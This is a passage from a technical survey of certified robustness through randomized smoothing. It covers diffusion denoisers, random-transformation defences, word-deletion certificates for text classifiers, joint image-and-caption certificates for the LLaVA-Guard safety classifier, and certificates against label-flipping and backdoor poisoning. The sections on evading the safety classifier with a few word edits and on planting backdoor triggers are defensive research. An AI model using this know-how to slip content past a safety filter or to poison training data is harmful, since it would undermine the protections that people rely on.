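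When the denoiser was trained using the classifier's gradients, the frozen CIFAR-10 classifier performed almost as well as the noise-trained one, but the frozen ImageNet classifier fell far short of its noise-trained counterpart. This may be partly because Salman and colleagues lacked the computing power to train an ImageNet denoiser from scratch on the stability loss. They instead trained denoisers on squared error and used the stability loss only to fine-tune them. They also applied the method to commercial services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai without access to the underlying models.

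Denoised smoothing still requires training on noisy images, but it trains a separate network to recover the clean image rather than predict a class.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, so a trained one is already a very good denoiser. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a diffusion model with an existing classifier, without any further training. The only technical step is to match the noise used in randomized smoothing to the noise the diffusion model was trained to remove.

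A diffusion model learns from images at many timesteps t. At timestep t it receives √α_t·x + √(1 − α_t)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α_t falls towards zero as t increases. Smoothing produces x + σε, without the shrinking factor on x. Multiplying by √α_t gives √α_t·x + √α_t·σε, which has the right form if α_tσ² = 1 − α_t, or

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

For one noisy copy at σ = 0.5, the procedure is:

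1. Rescale the pixels from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 1, which the diffusion model expects. The range is twice as wide, so σ becomes 1.0.
2. Find the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = 1, so that α_t = 0.5.
3. Add the noise to the image and multiply the result by √0.5, about 0.71.
4. Run the diffusion model once at that timestep and take its estimate of the clean image.
5. Classify the estimate with the frozen classifier.

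The vote and the radius then follow Cohen and colleagues' procedure, and halving the radius converts it back to the 0-to-1 scale.

Image generators normally repeat the denoising step hundreds of times. Here a single step worked better, because each repetition adds fresh noise and the model fills in sharp details that were not in the original. A single step gives a blurrier but more faithful picture. A newer sampler that adds no fresh noise beat the single step. At σ = 1.0, it raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

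The ImageNet results were a large improvement on the custom denoisers:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser, frozen classifier | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Gaussian noise training | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best earlier method with special training | 57% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Diffusion model, frozen classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

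Carlini and colleagues write that their frozen classifier outperforms retrained models up to radius 2, but in their own reported results an earlier method is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. The frozen classifier is well behind at radius 3.0. They attribute this to the diffusion model's tendency to invent content from the wrong class under heavy noise.

The models compared at small radii also differ in more than their training method. The frozen classifier was BEiT, a transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy that was pretrained on extra data, while Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues tested a frozen Wide ResNet without extra data, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%. That is higher than the 41% achieved with a custom denoiser, but lower than the 60.4% achieved by the best earlier method that used special training and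 no extra data.

Training the diffusion model on a wide range of noise levels seems to help in its own right. Carlini and colleagues trained several denoisers on CIFAR-10 and measured a frozen classifier's accuracy on images denoised from σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% when the denoiser had trained only at that level, 68.1% with three levels, and 72.3% with the full range. A denoiser trained only at σ = 0.25 gave 16.2%, so a custom denoiser has to match the smoothing noise, just as a noise-trained classifier does.

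Avoiding training increases the computation needed for each query. The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 copies a second on an A100 card, so a certificate from 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

### Fine-tuning on denoised images

Denoised images still differ from the photographs a classifier trained on, and a short round of fine-tuning can adapt it to them. Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the same diffusion model throughout:

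| Classifier | Extra data | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, frozen | No | 70.6% | 55.7% | 26.1% |
| Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7% | 63.8% | 36.4% |
| ViT, frozen | Yes | 76.7% | 63.0% | 32.1% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning helped the Wide ResNet more, and brought it level with a frozen transformer trained on far more data. For anyone with access to the weights, fine-tuning looks well worth doing, since it takes little time compared with the original training.

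Making a model noise-tolerant may not require changing many weights. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) updated only 1% of an ImageNet classifier's parameters and reported higher certified robustness than earlier denoised smoothing at every setting tested. *DiffSmooth* (2023) instead put a diffusion model in front of classifiers already trained for smoothing and added a local smoothing step after denoising, which outperformed eight baselines.

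Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why fine-tuning helps. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as ε̂ when it was really ε, the denoised image is

$$x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon)$$

with σ on the model's own scale. The error therefore grows with σ even if the quality of the estimate doesn't change. They measured this on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the distance between clean and denoised versions rose steadily with the noise. Their remedy resembles SmoothAdv, but the search changes the noise and leaves the image alone. Starting from a random draw, it looks for nearby noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, and the classifier trains on the result. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

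Even a well-adapted classifier needs little noise for small radii and a lot for large ones. Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes one noise level for all inputs, but Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the level can vary if it is constant throughout the region being certified. They use two votes:

1. A smoothed estimator chooses a noise level for the image from a short list, and certifies a radius R_σ within which that choice stays the same.
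2. A smoothed classifier votes at the chosen level and certifies a radius R_c.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the allowed failure probabilities add up.

Both votes use a diffusion denoiser, and the second adds about 60% to the computation per query. To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify the training images at every candidate noise level, with 100 noisy copies each, and label each image with the level that gave the largest radius. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% higher at radius 0.5 and 20.0% higher at radius 0.75 than with earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input. On ImageNet, the gain was 17.1% at radius 1.0. The CIFAR-10 gains are relative, so a 20% gain on an accuracy of 40% would be eight percentage points.

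### Sampling instead of noise and a vote

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, also protect an ordinary classifier without changing it, but they aim to remove the adversarial perturbation itself. Their tool is an energy-based model, a network U that assigns low values to realistic images. Starting from the query, it repeats the update

$$X_{k+1}=X_k-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla U(X_k)+\tau Z_k$$

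where Z_k is fresh Gaussian noise and τ is a step size. The gradient pulls the image towards realistic ones while the noise gradually erases fine adversarial detail. The object usually remains recognisable for a long time. Up to 100 steps gave almost no protection, so Hill and colleagues use 1,500. They average the classifier's scores over about 150 separate runs, which makes 225,000 updates for one stable prediction.

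On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the defended classifier had 84.1% clean accuracy and 54.9% accuracy under an attack designed for this defence. Three versions of adversarial training scored between 45.8% and 62.5% under projected gradient descent. The first classifier scored 0% without the sampling.

Hill and colleagues sort defences by whether the classifier was trained on natural, adversarial or transformed images. On this view, training on transformed images resembles adversarial training, mostly because both change the classifier in advance, while sampling can protect an existing one. But unlike random transformations, adversarial training searches for the worst input. In Hill and colleagues' comparison, a classifier trained on masked and reconstructed images scored only 15% under attack, much less than any adversarially trained classifier.

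The 54.9% is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The attack estimates its gradient as if the sampler returned its input unchanged, and an attack with a more accurate gradient might find more errors. Averaging over random runs also doesn't provide Cohen and colleagues' certificate. Their proof requires Gaussian noise to be added to the raw input before any other processing, but this sampler's first step also moves the image by an amount that depends on the image.

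## Random transformations, text edits and randomised training sets

Many defences transform an image at random before classifying it. Like Hill and colleagues' sampler, they average over random runs but give no certificate. They closely resemble randomized smoothing, and for a while their results under attack looked better.

### Random crops, resizes and colour changes

In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which draws several transformations from a large pool and applies them in random order. The pool includes crops, rotations, blurs, colour changes and JPEG compression. They reported that BaRT achieved 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

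A defence of this kind can answer from a single random draw or from a vote over many, which makes the answer depend less on chance. Suppose the network is right on 90% of the transformed copies of an image. A single draw is then wrong one time in ten, and someone who submits the image ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A vote over 100 copies is practically always right. But if an attacker alters the image so that the network is right on only 40% of copies and gives one particular wrong class on the rest, a single draw is still right 40% of the time, while the vote is nearly always wrong.

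In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT, whose code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 88.10% on clean images. When each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, accuracy fell to 52.32% under an attack like the one in the original evaluation and to 25.24% under an attack that modelled the transformations more accurately. Because the defence was the same in both tests, at least 27 percentage points of its apparent robustness came from the weakness of the first attack.

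BaRT might have used badly chosen transformations. To rule this out, Sitawarin and colleagues built their own version from a pool of 33 transformations and tuned the strength and frequency of each one for robustness. Their system averages the network's scores over the random draws, which worked slightly better than counting votes. The table compares their system with other defences under changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

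| System | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.10% | 0.00% | 95.41% | 0.00% |
| Tuned random transformations | 81.12% | 29.91% | 89.04% | 6.34% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80.69% | 41.30% | 88.83% | 8.68% |
| Adversarial training alone | 81.90% | 45.30% | 78.25% | 37.10% |

The transformations give some protection on CIFAR-10, though less than adversarial training. On Imagenette they give very little, which earlier tests would have missed. The usual attack on randomised defences left accuracy at 70.79%, and AutoAttack left it at 85.46%. AutoAttack stops as soon as it finds a misclassification, but a randomised model may classify the same input correctly on the next draw. When Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as misclassified if the model got it wrong at any point during AutoAttack,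 accuracy was 77.34%, still far above the true accuracy under attack.

### The invariance argument

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) give a more general reason to distrust such defences in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. (This is a different group from Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, who compared noisy training with smoothing.) The paper shows that most of these defences have too little randomness to withstand even projected gradient descent, an attack designed for deterministic networks. It also describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance, the degree to which the network gives the same answer whatever random transformation is applied.

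A random crop can protect an ordinary network by disrupting a perturbation that an attacker fitted to the whole image. It also makes clean images harder to recognise, so accuracy falls, and the defender trains the network on random crops to recover it. But this training also makes the network's output less sensitive to cropping on perturbed images, which weakens the defence. In the extreme case, the network f satisfies f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every transformation t, so the defended system is equivalent to f. Any perturbation that fools f then fools the system too, even if the system takes a vote over a million crops.

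The invariance argument does not count against randomized smoothing, even though smoothing also needs a network that handles randomness. Stability under Gaussian noise increases the certified radius, which is a guarantee against perturbations that stability under cropping does not provide.

If a perturbation δ changes every pixel of an image x, no crop of x is also a crop of x + δ, so f can return "cat" on every crop of x and "dog" on every crop of x + δ. Gaussian noise makes this impossible because the possible noisy copies of the two images overlap. Any noisy copy of x could also have come from x + δ, and f has to give that copy the same label in both cases.

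The extreme case of the invariance argument, a classifier whose output is completely unaffected by the noise, can't arise for Gaussian noise either, except trivially. Gaussian noise can move any image close to any other, so the classifier would have to give the same answer almost everywhere.

The argument does seem right that a vote changes fewer answers as the network becomes more stable. That fits the finding of Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues that noise-trained networks resisted attack about as well without a vote as with one. But a certificate requires only that the noisy copies of nearby inputs overlap and that the defender can calculate by how much, not that g do better than f under attack.

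### Deleting words instead of adding noise

Li could add Gaussian noise to network measurements before a template turned them into text, but it can't be added to the words of an ordinary sentence. For text, random deletion can create the overlap. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes each word independently with some probability, often 90%, classifies the remaining text, and takes a vote over thousands of repetitions.

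Suppose an attacker replaces r words, and the defender deletes each word with probability ψ. In a share ψʳ of the copies, all r replaced words disappear, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. At worst, the attacker wins all the other copies, a share of 1 − ψʳ. If the correct class had a share p_A of the vote on the original, its share on the altered text is therefore at least

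$$p_A-(1-\psi^{\,r})$$

With two classes, the answer is safe as long as its guaranteed share of the vote exceeds one half. At a deletion rate of ψ = 0.9 and with p_A = 0.95, that share is 54% after five words are replaced and 48% after six, so the certificate covers five replacements. Even with a unanimous vote, it would cover only six. At ψ = 0.5 a unanimous vote would not be enough to cover even one, which is why the deletion rates have to be so high.

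The guarantee is measured in edits, which are words that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Random deletion covers insertions because a copy of the altered text that drops the inserted words could also have come from the original. Similar reasoning covers deletions. An older method, RanMASK, replaces words with a mask symbol instead of removing them. Masking preserves the number of words, so copies of texts with different lengths never match, and RanMASK's guarantee covers only replacements.

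Huang and colleagues split text at the spaces, so a typing error counts as one replaced word however many letters it changes. Removing a space counts as two edits because it replaces two words with one new word. The count does not reflect meaning, so inserting "not" is a single edit, and a classifier certified for one edit provably keeps its answer even when the insertion reverses the sense of the review. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

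A fixed deletion rate suits some lengths better than others. Deleting 90% of a 30-word review leaves three words, while an 800-word review could lose far more than 90% and still be clear. AdaptDel raises the rate with the length of the text, so that the number of surviving words stays roughly constant for long texts. For the IMDB film reviews the target is about 23 words, which means deleting about 97% of an 800-word review. Because the rate depends on length, inserting or deleting words also changes the rate, and much of the paper's proof deals with this. A variant, AdaptDel+, sets the number of surviving words separately for each range of lengths.

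The table gives accuracy without an attack, followed by the average number of certified edits, with wrong answers counted as zero.

| Dataset (average length) | No smoothing | 90% deletion | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp ratings (134 words) | 69.3% | 58.6%, 0.75 edits | 57.0%, 0.99 edits | 56.2%, 0.77 edits |
| IMDB reviews (231 words) | 93.5% | 88.3%, 2.35 edits | 88.0%, 2.86 edits | 88.1%, 2.77 edits |
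| SpamAssassin emails (228 words) | 98.0% | 97.8%, 5.03 edits | 97.7%, 6.25 edits | 96.9%, 12.35 edits |
| LUN news articles (270 words) | 99.2% | 98.2%, 4.94 edits | 97.9%, 5.65 edits | 95.1%, 10.69 edits |

Spam is evidently easy to recognise from a few scattered words, but it is harder to choose between five star ratings that way. The improvement given in the abstract is up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a certificate covers. Each further edit multiplies that number by millions, so the improvement amounts to roughly five more edits.

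Huang and colleagues also attacked their models, using 200 texts from each dataset. On IMDB, one word-replacement attack reduced AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.5% to 57.5% and an adversarially trained model's from 94.0% to 6.0%. Against an attack that could also insert and delete words, the adversarially trained model was more accurate, at 73.5% compared with AdaptDel's 66.5%. Attacks that ran out of time counted as failures, which may make the smoothed model look more robust than it is, because each of its answers takes 100 runs.

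### Does the language model need damaged text in training?

The deletion theorem holds for any base classifier, just as the Gaussian one does. Huang and colleagues nevertheless fine-tuned every smoothed model on texts with words missing. For AdaptDel+ they drew the deletion rate at random between 70% and 99%, because they chose the final rates only after training. They did not test a smoothed model without this fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much it contributed. A language model trained only on whole texts would probably perform poorly when given only a tenth of the words.

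Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, avoid the training by repairing the text, much as image denoisers do for noisy photographs. Their system uses GPT-3.5 through its public interface:

1. Ask a language model which words matter most, and discard the rest.
2. Mask some of the remaining words at random and fill the gaps with synonyms.
3. Group the resulting sentences by meaning and keep only the largest group.
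4. Classify those sentences and count the answers.

Repairing the text improves accuracy. In tests with another language model, Vicuna, on the SST-2 film-review sentences, clean accuracy was 84.2% with RanMASK's plain masks and 91.0% with CluCERT. One attack succeeded 52.3% of the time against RanMASK and 41.3% against CluCERT.

With GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues report an average certified radius of 1.58 replaced words on SST-2, 3.51 on news topics and 1.16 on school mathematics problems. RanMASK reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. But these radii depend on assumptions that an attacker could break:

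- The radius applies to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could change which words the language model keeps, so the two shortened texts might differ in several places.
- The bound includes a factor for how often a changed word alters the prediction. The proof needs its worst-case value, but the calculation uses an estimate from the clean input, which assumes that the prediction is independent of whether the changed words survive.
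- The proof requires two texts to become identical once the words that differ are masked. A synonym dictionary has to look up the hidden word, so masking "thoughtful" in one text and "polite" in the other could produce different sentences.

Keeping only the largest group also discards copies before the vote, and Khilji and colleagues found that this can produce false certificates for images. The figures are better read as estimates of robustness than as guarantees.

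### Text and images together

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) study LLaVA-Guard, a model that reads an image and text together and labels the pair as safe or unsafe. They use hateful memes in which the picture and caption each look harmless alone but are unsafe together. The attacker can make small changes to the picture and append tokens to the caption.

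Separate certificates for the picture and the caption do not guarantee robustness when an attacker changes both, because each holds only if the other part is unchanged. Suppose "unsafe" gets 80% of the vote, and the worst permitted change to either part can lower that share by 25 percentage points. Either change alone leaves a majority of 55%, but together they could reduce the vote to about 30%.

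Delattre and colleagues therefore add both kinds of noise at once, replacing each appended token with a random one 25% of the time and adding Gaussian noise to the picture. They find the worst classifier consistent with the combined vote. As in the Gaussian proof, this classifier accepts the noisy copies that become rarest after the attack. For each noisy caption, it accepts a half-space of noisy pictures. The position of the boundary depends on the caption, and two separate certificates do not account for this dependence.

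| Certificate | Average picture radius | Average number of appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Caption only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Both | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

Compared with a caption-only certificate, the joint certificate lowers the average radius only slightly here. If the attacker may replace existing tokens, the average falls much more, from 1.02 to 0.33. Delattre and colleagues note that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, so a large radius would not be desirable.

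The picture radii are much larger than those in the image experiments, but they use a different decision rule. The system calls a pair unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies are unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. With 10,000 copies, four unsafe answers are enough to establish that the share exceeds this threshold at the paper's 1% failure probability. At σ = 1, a pair whose copies split evenly gets a picture radius of about 3.9, whereas a majority vote would give it zero. The guarantee prevents an attacker from making an unsafe pair look safe, but it does not prevent false alarms. The averages cover 100 selected examples for which at least one method could certify something.

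LLaVA-Guard was already trained, and no noisy training was involved. An image denoiser cleaned up the pictures, and the caption noise affected only the appended tokens. A base model seems to need training on damaged text mainly when the damage is severe.

### Randomising the training set

An attacker may also tamper with the training data, for example by marking spam as legitimate email. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certify predictions against this by treating training and prediction as a single function. Its inputs are the training labels and the query, and its output is the predicted class. Since smoothing works for any function, they apply the randomness to the labels:

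1. Flip each training label independently with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the result and classify the query.
3. Repeat with fresh flips, and return the class that wins most often.

If the winner has a share p of the vote in a two-class problem, no attacker can change the answer by altering up to r labels, where

$$r\le\frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\!\big(\tfrac{q}{1-q}\big)}$$

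For q = 0.3 and p = 0.99, this certifies four altered labels. For q = 0.1 and the same p it certifies none, because less random flipping makes the attacker's changes stand out more. (A tighter but more expensive formula certifies about twice as many.)

Here, randomness in training produces a guarantee, unlike in noise-augmented training, because the final answer is a vote over the random draws. A single model trained on randomly flipped labels comes from one draw, and nothing limits how strongly it depends on any one label. Noise-augmented training uses many draws but also ends with a single model, and it doesn't measure how the prediction varies from draw to draw.

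A deliberately bad learning algorithm could answer every query with the label of one particular email. A single model trained this way looks like any other, but an attacker who knows about the flaw needs to change only that label. With q = 0.3, a vote over many such models would split 70 to 30. The formula would then certify robustness to zero altered labels, correctly revealing the weakness.

Training thousands of models for each answer would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a model that lets them bound the vote without that training. They fit a least-squares classifier to fixed image features, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights do not depend on the labels, so the effect of random flips is a sum of independent terms. The Chernoff bound then limits how often the sum lands on the wrong side, which gives a certificate with no sampling error.

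That also allows certificates that no sample could support. On Dogfish, a dog-versus-fish task with 1,800 training images, 81.3% of test images were classified correctly and certified against up to 23 altered labels. For an undefended model, changing 23 or fewer labels was enough to alter the prediction for over 99% of test images. The certified model flipped labels with a probability of 0.0001. By the formula above, certifying 23 changes at that rate requires the losing class to have a probability below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. The certificate assumes that the attacker cannot influence the features, which came from a network trained on other ImageNet classes.

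### Poisoned images and hidden triggers

A backdoor attack plants a pattern in some training images and later adds it to a query to trigger a particular answer. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) certifies against such attacks by randomising the training data and the query. Each model trains on a small random sample of the training set, with Gaussian noise added to the images and, if needed, random changes to the labels. The query also gets noise, and the models vote on the answer. There are 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

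The sampling leaves most poisoned images out of each model's training set, and the noise blurs those that remain. If 2% of the full training set is poisoned and each model trains on 50 images, a model gets one poisoned image on average, and 36% of models get none. An earlier defence, RAB, adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, so its certificate has to cover every poisoned image at once. In a set of 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, 2% is 260 images. If the attacker moves each by a distance of 1, the total perturbation has length √260, or about 16, and noise strong enough to cover that would ruin the model.

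Rose and Oprea turn this into a guarantee by bounding how much an attack can change the distribution of randomised training sets and queries. They measure this change with f-divergences, which can be calculated separately for the sampling, the image noise and the label noise and then combined. This avoids a new proof for every combination, and the method reproduces several earlier certificates exactly.

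On the ones and sevens, certified accuracy stayed above 45% with 2% of the training set poisoned, while RAB's certified accuracy was no longer useful beyond 0.5%. This is a large improvement over RAB, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer has about 50% certified accuracy on a balanced two-class task, however much of the training data the attacker controls.

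Image noise helped only when the attacker was limited to small changes. On MNIST, it certified considerably more poisoned images than sampling alone when each change had a length of at most 1, but almost no more when the limit was 2. Label noise helped only on two-class tasks. Sampling alone always gave the highest accuracy when there was no attack, presumably because its models learn from undamaged images.
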